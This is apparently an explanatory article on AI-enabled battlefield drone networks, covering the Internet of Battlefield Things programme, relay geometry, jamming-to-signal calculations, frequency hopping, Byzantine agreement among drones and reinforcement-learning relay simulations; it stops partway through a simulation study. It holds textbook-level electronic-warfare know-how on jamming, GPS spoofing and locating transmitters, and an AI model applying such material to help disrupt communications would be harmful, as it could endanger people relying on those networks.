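# Battlefield networks of AI-enabled drones and their military risks

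## What a battlefield network of drones is meant to do

A battlefield network of drones is a military communication system in which uncrewed aircraft gather information, relay messages, process data on board and sometimes carry weapons. The drones share the network with ground sensors, vehicles, soldiers' radios and command posts. Researchers working with the US Army call the wider idea the Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT), after the civilian Internet of Things, in which objects such as thermostats and lamps collect and exchange data over the internet.

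The main purpose of the network is to shorten the time between noticing something and acting on it. If a drone's sighting of a vehicle reaches a commander, an artillery unit and a second drone within moments, the army can respond before the vehicle moves. But an enemy can attack every radio link this depends on, and a drone that loses its link has to stop, go home or carry on alone.

### Where the idea came from

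Armies connected their equipment long before anyone used the term "internet of battle things". *The internet of battle things* (Kufakunesu, Myburgh and De Freitas, 2025), a survey of the field's communication problems, traces the idea to "network-centric warfare", a concept that military writers had outlined by 1999. That concept divided war into physical events, data about them and analysis of that data. Tarek Abdelzaher, the computer scientist who leads the US Army's research alliance on the subject, told the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems that plans to connect military "things" worldwide go back at least to the 1990s.

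Kott, Swami and West (2016) named the idea in *The Internet of Battle Things* and set much of its agenda. All three worked for US Army research organisations, and their article grew out of a November 2015 planning meeting that the Army Research Laboratory held with academics, industry scientists and military experts. They expected sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and wearable devices to crowd the battlefield, and thought networks of these things would probably dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years.

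Much of the article concerns scale. Participants at the meeting considered a million devices per square kilometre a reasonable figure to study, at least in a very large city where an army would use civilian devices as well as its own. Soldiers could not manage that many devices by hand, so the network would have to find devices, assign radio channels and reorganise itself with almost no human help. It would also produce far more data than anyone could read. The article describes human attention as a tighter limit than radio capacity, and participants guessed that the data would have to shrink by a factor of at least a quadrillion before it reached users. Both numbers are conjectures that the article does not derive.

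The paper's main concern, however, is the enemy, who would jam radio channels, destroy devices, plant malicious software and try to deceive the soldiers reading the results. It calls for a "get me home" capability, meaning enough remaining function to continue limited operations if the network collapses or nobody can trust it any longer.

Other writers use other names for much the same thing. Kufakunesu and colleagues found "Military Internet of Things" in the literature as early as 2012, along with "Internet of Military Things" and "Defence Internet of Things", and concluded that the terms are essentially interchangeable. *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions* (2025) uses "Internet of Battlespace Things", also abbreviated IoBT.

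The laboratory turned the agenda into a funded programme in 2017. The U.S. Army's *Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)* (2017), a public notice issued that March, defined an IoBT as a set of connected things that people or software can assemble for several missions at once. The set adapts, keeps learning and acts on its surroundings to support command. The Army wanted research on assembling such networks, making them manage themselves and spreading analysis across many devices. It expected to rely partly on devices it did not control, including civilian and enemy ones, so it treated security as part of every topic.

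By early October the U.S. Army Research Laboratory (2017) had chosen the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to lead the work. The university's Siebel School of computing put the award at $25 million for the first five years of a possible ten. The other members of the alliance, named IoBT REIGN, were Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California's Berkeley and Los Angeles campuses, the University of Massachusetts, the University of Southern California, the research institute SRI International and the laboratory's own scientists.

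The alliance did receive a second five years of funding. *IoBT REIGN Alliance receives 5-year extension worth up to $25.5M* (Applequist, 2022) reported progress in efficient computing on small devices, the theory of resilience and running AI without cloud support. The next aims included building networks of thousands or tens of thousands of devices and pairing different sensors, so that an enemy who hides a tank from a camera still has to hide its vibrations. IoBT REIGN now lists ten institutions, including Stanford University, Texas A&M University and the US Military Academy, but no longer Berkeley. The alliance met in March 2025 and has drawn up plans for its eighth and ninth years. Abdelzaher describes its product as scientific foundations, so its results help show whether the parts of an IoBT can work, but they are not evidence that any army has a complete one.

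### The four jobs of a drone

The most familiar job is sensing. A drone carries a camera, a heat sensor or a radio receiver to a place where a soldier cannot safely go. These aircraft vary widely in endurance. Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications*, list the Black Hornet Nano, which weighs about 18 grams and flies for about 25 minutes within two kilometres of its operator, and the RQ-4 Global Hawk, which stays up for more than 30 hours.

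A drone can also serve as a relay, a device that receives a signal and passes it on. Hills and buildings block many radio signals, but a relay in the air can often send them over these obstacles. The simplest type amplifies whatever it receives, including noise. A more capable type decodes the message and transmits a clean copy, which takes more processing. Al-Kamali and colleagues contrast both types with a drone that acts as a flying base station and serves users on the ground directly. The base station offers lower delay and simpler control, but it uses more power and gives the enemy one valuable target. Relays spread the risk over several aircraft, but they add delay and create more points to defend. The comparison is based on general characteristics, not on measurements from a common test.

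The third job is edge computing, which means processing data on or near the device that collected it. A civilian service might instead send everything to a distant data centre, but Abdelzaher pointed out that "we're not going to have a data center sitting on the battlefield". CAPSARII, a current European project on health sensors for soldiers, follows the same principle. According to *Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring* (2026), the sensor or a nearby device makes a first evaluation, which reduces delay and the volume of data on the network, while a server handles the heavier analysis.

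Finally, a drone can be a weapon. The MQ-9 Reaper and the Bayraktar TB2 carry munitions and return. The Harop is itself a munition that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters on its own. Networking changes this job more than the others, because one drone can strike a target that only a different drone has seen. A sensor error on one drone can then cause harm through a weapon several kilometres away.

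One drone may do several of these jobs, but each adds weight or drains power. Flying already uses several orders of magnitude more energy than communicating, as Al-Kamali and colleagues note, so a small relay drone usually leaves the network because it has to land, even if its radio still works. This is one argument for a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another without a separate pilot for each. A swarm can in principle replace a lost member, whereas a mission that depends on a single drone ends when that drone is lost. However, a swarm needs more coordination, which itself uses radio links.

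### How the devices connect

A node is any device that sends, receives or passes on data, and a hop is a transfer from one node to the next. In a mesh network, each node can pass data to several others and change the route when a link fails. If drone A normally reaches the command post through drone B, and B is lost, A can try drone C. Mesh networks appeal to armies because they don't depend on a fixed tower surviving.

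Latency is the delay between sending data over a link and its arrival. Bandwidth, in the everyday sense, is the amount of data the link can carry per second. High latency or low bandwidth can delay a message. A link with low bandwidth may deliver a short warning at once but take far too long to send a photograph.

A drone can send a short report of a sighting much faster than a photograph. Zigbee, a low-power radio standard that Kufakunesu and colleagues include among the options for an IoBT, carries up to 250 kilobits per second. At that rate, a compressed photograph of 200 kilobytes takes 6.4 seconds to send, while a 100-byte report giving the type, place and time of a sighting takes about three thousandths of a second. Military drones often have faster radios, but many nodes share the same channels, and a message uses more of the capacity each time it is relayed. Kott and colleagues expected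 military data to travel at least a few kilometres by radio before reaching a cable, compared with only a few metres for consumers' data.

Tactical 5G instead uses a private mobile-phone network that a military unit brings with it. The network has a base station on a vehicle or mast, and software that admits devices and directs their traffic. It gives the unit high data rates and low latency using technology that the commercial market has already paid to develop. However, all the devices that depend on one base station lose contact if the enemy finds and disables it. A force can also use a mesh of drones to extend the reach of a 5G cell.

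3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, already covers drones in its 5G releases. According to Al-Kamali and colleagues, Release 17 deals with their identification, tracking and secure communication, and Release 18 refines mobility and network resilience. 5G's successor, 6G, has no finished standard. 3GPP is studying it under Release 20 and plans the first specifications for Release 21, with commercial networks expected around 2030. Any performance figure for a "6G drone network" therefore comes from a design, a simulation or a prototype.

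### One message, from camera to commander and back

Suppose a small drone watches a road behind a ridge, and a second drone hovers above the ridge as a relay to a command post on the near side. The post's equipment is based on a scenario in *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), a proposal for security software in military coalitions. In that scenario, drones, ground sensors and soldiers' wearables share a local network with an edge processor, a message hub and a command server.

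The camera records a truck. At this stage the system has only an image, which fog, darkness or camouflage may have spoiled. The truck may also be a decoy.

A computer on the drone runs an image-recognition model over the pictures. It discards the empty ones and reduces the rest to a short report that gives the object's likely identity, such as a truck, along with its position, the time and the model's confidence. The report takes little bandwidth to send, but it leaves out most of the evidence, so people further along the chain cannot easily catch an error. The model may misread an ordinary scene or an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered to mislead it. Even a correct identification can come with the wrong coordinates, because drones commonly get their position from GPS satellites and an enemy can send false signals that the receiver takes for real ones, which is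 called spoofing.

The drone now transmits the report to the relay. The enemy can try to jam the signal, which means drowning it out with radio energy at the receiver, in this case the relay's antenna. The only sign of jamming at the sending drone may be a missing acknowledgement. To the operator, a jammed link usually looks broken, whereas a spoofed receiver can appear to work normally. If the relay does not respond, the drone can store the report and forward it later, though by then the truck may have gone.

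A relay drone can pass a report across a ridge. If an empty battery, a software fault or a missile disables the relay, a mesh network may still be able to send the report by another route. A relay under enemy control is harder to deal with. Encryption can stop the enemy from reading a message and digital signatures can reveal any change to it, but neither can make the relay pass the message on.

At the command post, the message hub distributes the report to the programs and people that need it. The edge processor compares it with other information, perhaps from a ground sensor that detected the truck passing. This is the first point where the system can correct a single drone's mistake, but many of the network's paths also meet here. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity*, the chief executive of a technology supplier argues that centralised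 systems give a consistent picture but lose a great deal of capability when one facility or link goes down. He says distributed systems keep working when cut off but may choose targets from a partial or outdated picture. He has products to sell, but the trade-off he describes follows from the layout of such networks.

Then the commander has to notice the report, believe it and decide what to do. More bandwidth does not help at this stage and may hurt, since it brings more reports. Kott and colleagues regarded inappropriate information as a key risk, because acting on it can lead to a worse outcome than having no information.

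The commander's order, such as an instruction to keep following the truck, travels back across the same hops and faces the same hazards. The drone has to verify that the order is genuine and apply it to a scene that has changed in the meantime, where the truck may now be beside a bus. If the order never arrives, the drone does whatever its designers and operators told it to do in that case.

### Degrees of autonomy

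What the drone can do at that moment depends on its onboard autonomy, its ability to act without instructions from an operator. At the low end, a pilot steers by radio and needs live video, so the drone is quickly lost if the link fails. A more autonomous drone flies between points that an operator has chosen, and a short interruption does little harm. Beyond that, a drone may navigate by camera when GPS fails, or keep tracking a target that a human has picked. At the far end, it selects and attacks a target without further human approval. Real systems mix these degrees, so a drone may fly entirely by itself but still need permission to fire.

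The founders of the field expected such a mixture. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, wrote of machines with "varying degrees of autonomy" and argued that machines would not survive long enough to be useful if they could not anticipate an intelligent adversary. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, assumed that future combatants would comply with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". That is a large assumption for a network under attack, because human control becomes hard to maintain when a link is broken.

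The network itself can be autonomous, whether or not the drones are. Its software can reroute messages or reassign radio channels without human input, and would have to at the scale Kott and colleagues imagined. Few people object to that. The moral and legal dispute is about decisions to use force, though the network's software can influence those too, since giving one report priority over another affects what the commander sees before deciding.

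### What planners ask for

Al-Kamali and colleagues say military communication requires 99.99% availability, latency under 100 milliseconds and secure, jam-resistant links. They attribute these requirements to a US Department of Defense standard, but the reference they give is a 2025 journal article by dos Santos de Souza and colleagues on the communication needs of military drones. It therefore seems safer to treat the numbers as a planning benchmark than as an official rule.

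The availability figure allows less than nine seconds of outage a day. If a message has to cross three links that each just meet the target and fail independently, the whole path is down for about 26 seconds a day and misses the target. A spare route would help, as long as the same jammer cannot block both routes.

During a delay of 100 milliseconds, a truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour moves only 1.5 metres. Distance adds almost nothing to the delay, since a radio signal covers 100 kilometres in about a third of a millisecond. The delay builds up inside the nodes as they process data, wait for a free channel and resend what did not get through. Meeting the 100-millisecond target makes little difference to a human decision that takes half a minute, but it matters far more for remote steering and for machines that react to one another. Kott and colleagues expected timing needs to range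 from real time to hours, so a single figure for all traffic is a rough guide at best.

### The concerns, and the evidence on them

This design raises concerns about autonomy, reliability and interference. A drone that is out of contact may attack something that a human with current information would have spared. Flat batteries, faulty software, crowded channels and mistaken identifications can break the chain even without enemy action. An enemy can also deliberately jam, spoof, hack or deceive the network, and may use the network's information against its users.

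The evidence on these concerns varies in how closely it resembles war. Mathematical theory and simulation can explore thousands of cases, but only under the conditions researchers build in. Laboratory experiments add real hardware, and field trials add weather, terrain and distance, usually with a cooperative opponent or none. Incident reports and security audits document actual failures, often of one system at a time. Observers of the war in Ukraine can watch a real enemy adapt, but they depend on wreckage, interviews and both sides' claims. Experiments can't settle what armies should permit, which is a matter for legal and ethical argument. The research literature is strongest on mild conditions. Al-Kamali and colleagues found that earlier surveys of drone communication dealt mainly with civilian uses, and that the underlying studies tended to assume stable surroundings, dependable GPS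 and little hostile interference. Military research could fill some of that gap, but Kufakunesu and colleagues report that governments keep much of it secret.

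## What theory says about relays, distance and jamming

Geometry and arithmetic set some limits on a battlefield network, whatever equipment an army buys. These limits explain why armies want relays in the air and why those relays are exposed to the enemy.

### Height and the radio horizon

At the frequencies most tactical radios use, signals travel in nearly straight lines. The curve of the Earth therefore blocks the path between two distant antennas, even over open sea. Engineers call the greatest distance at which a direct signal can still arrive the radio horizon. For antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, it is

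d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres.

The square roots come from the geometry of a sphere. A line from height h that just touches a sphere of radius R is about √(2Rh) long. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so signals travel a little beyond the visible horizon. Engineers allow for this by using 4/3 of the Earth's real radius, as does ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry *radio horizon range (RHR)*.

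Two soldiers holding radios 2 metres above flat ground lose contact at about 12 km. A relay drone at 120 metres has a clear path to a hand-held radio up to about 51 km away, and a drone at 3,000 metres has one up to about 231 km away. Two soldiers on opposite sides of the lower drone could exchange messages through it while 102 km apart. Extra height brings diminishing returns, since the higher drone flies 25 times as high but reaches only about four and a half times as far.

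The formula assumes a smooth globe, but a ridge or a row of buildings can block the path at a much shorter distance. It also applies equally to the enemy, so a jammer or listening post 2 metres above the ground has a clear path to the lower drone from 51 km away. Argos Press' *Communications Electronic Protection*, a textbook chapter on defending military radios, notes that armies also usually put ground relays on hilltops, where they are most vulnerable to interception and jamming. Moving a ground station down the slope facing away from the enemy can preserve the link while the hill shields the station. A drone can hide behind terrain only by flying low, which gives up much of its radio range.

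### How a signal weakens with distance

A clear path does not guarantee a usable signal. Radio energy spreads out as it travels, over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of the distance. The standard equation, which appears in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* course slides, is

received power = P × G₁ × G₂ × (λ ÷ 4πd)²

where P is the transmitter's power, λ the wavelength and d the distance. G₁ and G₂ are the gains of the two antennas, a measure of how strongly each one concentrates energy in a particular direction. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power, and ten times the distance leaves a hundredth. This is free-space path loss, although nothing absorbs the energy.

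Radio signals weaken faster with distance when the antennas are near the ground. The signal reaches the receiver both directly and by reflection from the ground, and at longer distances the two copies largely cancel. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, therefore uses a rule in which power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the received power to a sixteenth. For frequencies between 30 and 1,000 megahertz and antennas no more than five metres up, he finds that the rule applies beyond roughly one kilometre.

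Under the same rule, received power rises with the square of each antenna's height, so lifting one antenna from 2 to 120 metres multiplies the power by 3,600. At 400 megahertz, the rule holds only when the receiver is more than about four kilometres away. A drone therefore extends the horizon and also delivers a much stronger signal within it.

### Two types of relay

A relay halfway along a clear path receives four times the power that would arrive at the far end. Under the fourth-power rule, a halfway relay receives sixteen times as much. The signal that reaches the destination then depends on how the relay processes what it receives.

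An amplify-and-forward relay, the simpler type, boosts noise along with the signal. Suppose each hop alone would deliver a signal 100 times as strong as the background noise. With one relay between sender and receiver, the noise of both hops adds up, so the signal arrives only about 50 times as strong as the noise. After ten hops, it is about 10 times as strong.

A decode-and-forward relay corrects the errors it can, then sends a clean copy, so noise does not build up from hop to hop. But decoding takes time, and the relay cannot forward a message it fails to decode. Al-Kamali and colleagues recommend amplifying for short or urgent links and decoding for long routes with several hops.

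Jamming strengthens the case for decoding. As Argos Press points out, a relay that automatically rebroadcasts whatever it receives will also rebroadcast a jamming signal, possibly to receivers the jammer could not have reached. The textbook's remedy is some form of manual control, which is easier to arrange at a crewed hilltop station than on a drone.

### Jamming as a ratio at the receiver

A jammer works against a receiver, not a transmitter. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from an electronic-warfare textbook, gives the example of a drone's data link. To block the drone's video, the jammer has to overpower the signal at the ground station, but to block the pilot's commands, it has to do so at the drone. One jammer may therefore cut only one direction, and the pilot may still see video from a drone that no longer receives commands.

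The measure of success is the strength of the jamming divided by the strength of the wanted signal, both at the receiver. Engineers write this as J/S. Dividing the free-space equation for the jammer by the same equation for the transmitter gives

J/S = (jammer power × gain) ÷ (transmitter power × gain) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

The wavelength cancels out, and so does the receiving antenna's gain if the antenna is equally sensitive toward the transmitter and the jammer. The U.S. Air Force Academy slides give the inverse ratio, signal to jamming.

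Suppose a receiver is 10 km from a 1-watt transmitter and 20 km from a 10-watt jammer, with identical antennas and clear paths. J/S is 10 × (10 ÷ 20)² = 2.5, so the jamming is two and a half times as strong as the message at the receiver. If the transmitter moves to within 2 km, J/S falls to 10 × (2 ÷ 20)² = 0.1. The transmitter would need 25 watts to achieve the same ratio from 10 km.

A relay 2 km from the receiver gives the same J/S of 0.1 on the last hop, but the relay has to receive the message first. If it sits on the line between the two radios, the transmitter is 8 km away, and J/S at the relay is between about 1.3 and 2, depending on where the jammer is. A single relay close to the receiver therefore mostly moves the weak point to the first hop, and protecting the whole route takes several short hops.

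The example only works if the signal paths are clear. Two antennas 2 metres above the ground and 20 km apart are beyond each other's horizon, so either the jammer or the receiver would have to be much higher.

In Warrington's low-antenna example, two radios are 3 km apart and a jammer is 4 km from one of them. His figures correspond to 5-watt radios with antennas at 1.5 metres and an 8-watt jammer with an antenna at 3 metres. The jammer is farther away and only slightly more powerful, but its signal arrives about twice as strong as the message because doubling an antenna's height quadruples the received power.

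He then calculates the parity distance, which is the distance between the radios at which the two signals arrive equally strong. Here it is about 2.5 km. It shrinks to 1.9 km if the jammer is 3 km away and grows to 3.1 km if the jammer is 5 km away. In each case it is about 63% of the jammer's distance, so a force that knows roughly where a jammer is can estimate how short its own links should be. Warrington warns that the jamming side may report a link as cut when the radios have simply moved closer together.

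Some links can keep working when the jamming is stronger than the signal. One classroom problem in the U.S. Air Force Academy slides assumes a link that works until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal, so it would still work at the ratio of 2.5 in the first example.

Radios resist jamming partly through spread spectrum, which uses a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs. In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter replaces each bit with a longer coded pattern. A receiver that knows the code turns each pattern back into a bit, and the same operation spreads out any jamming that does not follow the code. According to Argos Press, spreading the signal over 100 times the bandwidth means a jammer needs 100 times the power for the same effect. The drawback is the extra bandwidth or, within a fixed band, a much lower data rate.

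Frequency hopping is the other common version. The US Army's SINCGARS radio changes frequency 111 times a second between 30 and 88 megahertz, so a jammer that stays on one frequency interferes with it only for brief moments.

### Chains, spare routes and shared failures

Several short hops resist jamming better than a single long one, but each hop adds a point of failure. If a message needs four hops and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With ten hops, that falls to about 60%. This matters for the chains of relay drones that observers have reported over Ukraine.

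Resending helps if failures are brief and random. When each relay can try a second time, a hop fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 cases, and the four-hop chain's success rate rises to about 99%. A jammer that stays on blocks the second attempt as well as the first.

A second chain offers another kind of protection. If two four-hop chains fail independently, both are down about 3.4% of the time (0.185 × 0.185), so at least one works about 97% of the time. But if one jammer causes every failure and always hits both chains together, the second chain adds nothing and the figure stays at 81%.

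In most real cases, some failures would be shared and others independent. Suppose a jammer is active 10% of the time and cuts both chains when it is on, while the remaining failures are independent. Each chain alone still works 81% of the time, but the pair works about 89% of the time instead of the 97% expected if all failures were independent. Adding more chains through the same area could never raise the figure above 90%, because the jammer would cut those too.

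Planners have known for decades that one jammer can affect several nodes at once. By 1995 NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, had described a computer model that could calculate one jammer's effect on up to five communication nodes simultaneously. The defence is to make the routes differ in ways that affect jamming. Argos Press lists sending the same data over different paths, on different frequencies or at different times. Routes through two drones side by side on the same channel don't differ in any of these ways.

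The same chapter also advises armies to use identical radios throughout a force, because an enemy can tell units apart by their equipment. This is sensible against eavesdroppers, but identical radios also share software faults, so a single fault can disable both routes. The independence formula does not help an army choose between concealing its units' identities and protecting its routes from a shared fault.

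### Why more hops and more nodes slow the network

Relaying has drawbacks besides reduced reliability. A typical tactical relay cannot send and receive on the same channel at once, because its own transmission would drown out the incoming one. Some relays can do both by cancelling their own signal, but Al-Kamali and colleagues warn that this cancellation may be unreliable under attack.

Suppose a direct link carries 12 megabits a second. With one relay, the two hops have to take turns, so a message stream gets at most 6 megabits a second. With two relays and three hops it gets at most 4, because the third hop's transmission would interfere with reception on the first. In a longer chain, hops that are far enough apart can use the channel simultaneously, so adding relays eventually stops slowing a single stream. But in a busy network each relay also carries other nodes' traffic. *Capacity of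 Ad Hoc Wireless Networks*, by Li, Blake and colleagues, links the surprisingly low capacity of early simulated networks to this forwarding.

Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out what happens as such a network grows. They considered n nodes scattered at random over a fixed area, each able to transmit W bits a second and each sending data to a randomly chosen destination. The rate each node can sustain is of the order of

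W ÷ √(n log n)

and so shrinks towards zero as n grows. Placing the nodes and arranging the traffic as favourably as possible improves this only to the order of W ÷ √n.

The rate depends on how far each transmission reaches. With longer hops, fewer nodes have to forward each message, which saves capacity in proportion to the length of the hop. But a longer-range transmission also silences every other node in a larger area, and that area grows with the square of the range. This loss outweighs the saving, so short hops are better, but below a certain range the network breaks into pieces. The formula gives the rate at roughly the shortest range that keeps the network connected.

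Going from 100 nodes to 10,000 cuts each node's share by a factor of about 14, even though the whole network carries about seven times as much. With the million devices that Kott and colleagues imagined in a square kilometre, each share would be about 170 times smaller than with 100 devices in the same area. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the radios, so it gives the ratio between networks of different sizes, but not the speed of any particular network.

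By Gupta and Kumar's formula, a network with 100 sources would need about 4,500 extra nodes, used only as relays, to give each source five times the throughput. Mobile-phone companies avoid this limit on throughput by connecting their local base stations with cables. An army that joined many tactical 5G cells by ordinary radio instead would face the same limit among the base stations.

The limit constrains local traffic much less. If nodes communicate only with near neighbours, each node's data rate need not fall as the network grows. This is a strong theoretical argument for edge computing, which keeps most data off the wider network.

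Later theoretical work found that cooperating nodes could exceed the throughput given by the formula. *Hierarchical Cooperation Achieves Optimal Capacity Scaling in Ad Hoc Networks* describes a scheme in which groups of nodes transmit and receive together, like the parts of one large antenna. Total throughput can then grow almost in proportion to the number of nodes. *Linear Capacity Scaling in Wireless Networks* (2010) shows that the full gain is possible only if the network covers a large enough area relative to the wavelength. For a million devices in a square kilometre, using a 10-centimetre wavelength and ignoring constants and logarithms, total throughput would be about 1,000 units with ordinary relaying and 10,000 with cooperation, compared with a million if it grew in full proportion to the number of devices. Cooperation also requires close coordination among nodes, which a jammer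 would attack.

### Agreement when some nodes lie

In the cases so far, nodes sometimes stop transmitting but never send false messages. A captured drone may send different false messages to different neighbours. This hardly matters when the drone is only passing on a report that others can check, but it matters a great deal when a group must make a joint decision, such as which drone should replace a lost relay.

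Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signed messages, a group of n nodes can guarantee agreement among its honest members only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

where f is the number of nodes that may lie. Four drones can tolerate one liar and ten can tolerate three. A swarm of twelve still tolerates only three.

An example with three drones shows why the requirement is so high. Drone A is supposed to tell B and C whether the new relay should go east or west. B hears "east" from A, but C reports that A said "west". B cannot tell whether A sent conflicting orders or C is lying. If C is lying, B should follow A and choose east, so B must also choose east when A is the liar, because the two cases look identical to it. But when A is the liar, C has heard "west" from A while B reports "east", so C chooses west by the same reasoning and the two honest drones disagree.

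A fourth drone solves this. Each of the three receivers compares the message it got from A with the messages the other two report getting, and takes the majority. If A sends everyone the same message and one receiver misreports it, the other two still have a majority for the correct message. If A is the drone sending false messages, all three receivers report accurately what they got, so they compare the same set of messages and reach the same answer.

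Digital signatures weaken the requirement, because C can no longer misquote a message that A has signed. If messages also arrive within a known time, honest nodes can agree despite any number of liars. But jamming can delay messages by an unknown amount. A jammed honest drone then looks the same as a captured one that stays silent, and the 3f + 1 requirement applies again, even with signatures.

In a sparse mesh, lying nodes can also control what passes between other nodes. Without signatures, any two nodes need at least 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediate node to prevent this, where f is the maximum number of lying nodes. A large swarm strung out in a line cannot meet that condition however many drones it has.

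The bound also depends on the group knowing who its members are. Al-Kamali and colleagues describe attacks in which an enemy imitates valid data-link messages and creates phantom nodes. If the network accepts these nodes as members, one transmitter can add many members that send false messages. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since ten uncompromised drones that all mistake a decoy for a truck will still agree with each other.

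### Transmitting strongly and being found

A transmitter can overcome jamming by using more power, but a stronger signal is also easier for the enemy to detect. On a clear path, the distance at which a given receiver can pick up a signal grows with the square root of the transmitter's power. In the earlier example, raising the power from 1 watt to 25 would overcome the jammer, but an enemy receiver could then detect the transmitter from five times as far away. Two receivers that each measure the signal's direction can locate the transmitter where their bearings cross.

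Shorter hops ease this conflict. A transmitter 2 km from its receiver needs only 0.04 watts to deliver as strong a signal as 1 watt delivers over 10 km. But each relay is another transmitter the enemy can find, and a relay flying at 120 metres has a clear path to their receivers that a soldier's radio on the ground lacks.

Al-Kamali and colleagues advise relays to transmit at the lowest power that still gives the required quality. They also suggest very high frequencies in the V-band, where oxygen in the air blocks the signal at a distance, but they think perfect concealment is unlikely. Argos Press adds directional antennas, which send less energy towards the enemy, and very short transmissions, which may end before anyone can take a bearing. Spread spectrum also helps hide the signal by thinning it out over a wide band. Directional antennas suit a link between two fixed points much better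 than a swarm in which every drone has several moving neighbours.

Encryption does not stop the enemy from detecting that someone is transmitting, and depending on the type of encryption, the enemy may also see who is addressing whom. Complete radio silence removes the signal, but according to the chapter it also restricts a force and can leave it more vulnerable. The choice is harder for a relay, which cannot pass on messages without transmitting.

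### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat drones as fixed points with steady links. Real drones bank and turn, which can put the airframe between two antennas, and their neighbours change from minute to minute. Granelli, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) Communications* that early aerial networks used methods from mobile ground networks and failed because the connections changed too quickly in three dimensions. Gupta and Kumar assumed stationary nodes and a perfect schedule based on full knowledge of every node's position and demand for data, and they expected real networks without those advantages to do worse. Their model leaves out the option of storing data on a drone and flying it to its destination, which can relieve a crowded channel when the data can wait.

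Drones can also improve their links by moving to where the connection is best, and researchers have simulated drones that learn where to place themselves as relays. But Al-Kamali and colleagues found that many methods for optimising a relay network assume central control and exact knowledge of users' locations. Research on placement mostly neglects hiding from the enemy, and research on secure links concentrates on passive eavesdroppers rather than jammers.

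The biggest simplification is to treat the enemy as passive. The jamming ratio describes one moment, with the jammer in a known place at a known power. Warrington describes reactive jammers, which transmit only when they detect a signal, and versions that use machine learning to improve their response. Against such jammers, the 95% in the chain calculation is no longer fixed by the equipment. The enemy can put all its effort into one of the four hops, and the chain can then be no more reliable than that hop.

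## Simulations of drone networks that learn

Most academic claims that AI improves drone networks come from simulations. A simulation, unlike the formulas, can move the drones, their users and the jammer, and record how much data gets through over thousands of trials. Many of these simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

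### How a relay drone learns

Suppose a drone relays messages between a patrol and a command post. Its software needs a description of the current situation, called the state, such as the drone's position on a map grid and its remaining battery. It also needs a list of possible actions, such as moving one square or staying put. After each action, the simulator returns a reward, a number the designer chose to measure success. Here the reward is the number of megabits delivered in the next second.

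In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, the software keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The estimate covers the immediate reward and the rewards that should follow. After each step the software corrects it:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate.

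Suppose the drone's estimate for moving east from its present square is 10. It moves east and delivers 4 megabits, and the best estimate in the new square is 12. With γ = 0.9, this result suggests a value of 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8 for the move. With α = 0.1, the software moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 10 to 14.8, which gives 10.48.

Suppose an enemy switches on a jammer, and the same move is now worth only 4.5. The estimate falls to about 9.9 on the next visit, and the software takes seven visits to close half the gap between its old estimate and the new value. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but it would also make the drone overreact to a single lucky or unlucky transmission. Designers therefore usually do most of the training in a simulator before the flight, so the drone's performance depends on how well the simulated enemy matched the real one.

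A table of estimates becomes unmanageable when there are many possible states. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q, including for states it has never encountered.

### When several drones learn at once

When several drones learn at once, each sees only part of the situation, and the other drones' behavior changes as they learn. If drone A has learned to hover north of the patrol because drone B covers the south, A's estimates become wrong as soon as B changes its behavior. The reward is also harder to interpret, because if the team delivers more data after five drones have all moved, the total does not show which move helped.

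The number of possible joint actions also grows quickly as drones are added. One drone with 21 possible actions is easy to handle, but five such drones have about four million joint actions at every step.

These simulations usually use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a program called a critic uses data from the whole simulated battlefield to calculate whether the team did better or worse than expected. Each drone adjusts its behaviour based on the result. In flight, the drones operate without the critic. Each acts on what it can observe locally, so the team does not need a central controller that a jammer could cut off.

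The method suits a simulator, where the critic can use all the simulated data. In some studies this includes the state of the jammer, which a real enemy would not provide.

### Placing relays

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained five drones to relay messages between five pairs of moving combat vehicles. Each drone could stay in place or move in one of six directions, and could transmit at one of three power levels, giving it 21 possible actions. The drones' shared reward rose with total data throughput and fell with collision risk and energy use.

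The channel model assumes that signal strength depends only on distance, as in free space, with no buildings or random fading. Two jammers transmit constantly at 0.5 watts from fixed points 8.5 metres apart. The baselines are random movement and several hand-written rules, such as flying towards the midpoint of the nearest vehicle pair while keeping clear of other drones.

The abstract reports about 50% more throughput than the rule-based methods, with almost no collisions. The main text gives throughput as "above 150% and nearly 200%", presumably of the rule-based methods' level, which would make the abstract's figure the low end. The drones first learned to keep away from the jammers. Later in training they moved closer again, because the better links to the vehicles outweighed the extra interference. The designers had not programmed either behaviour, but the reward measured throughput,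 which jamming lowered.

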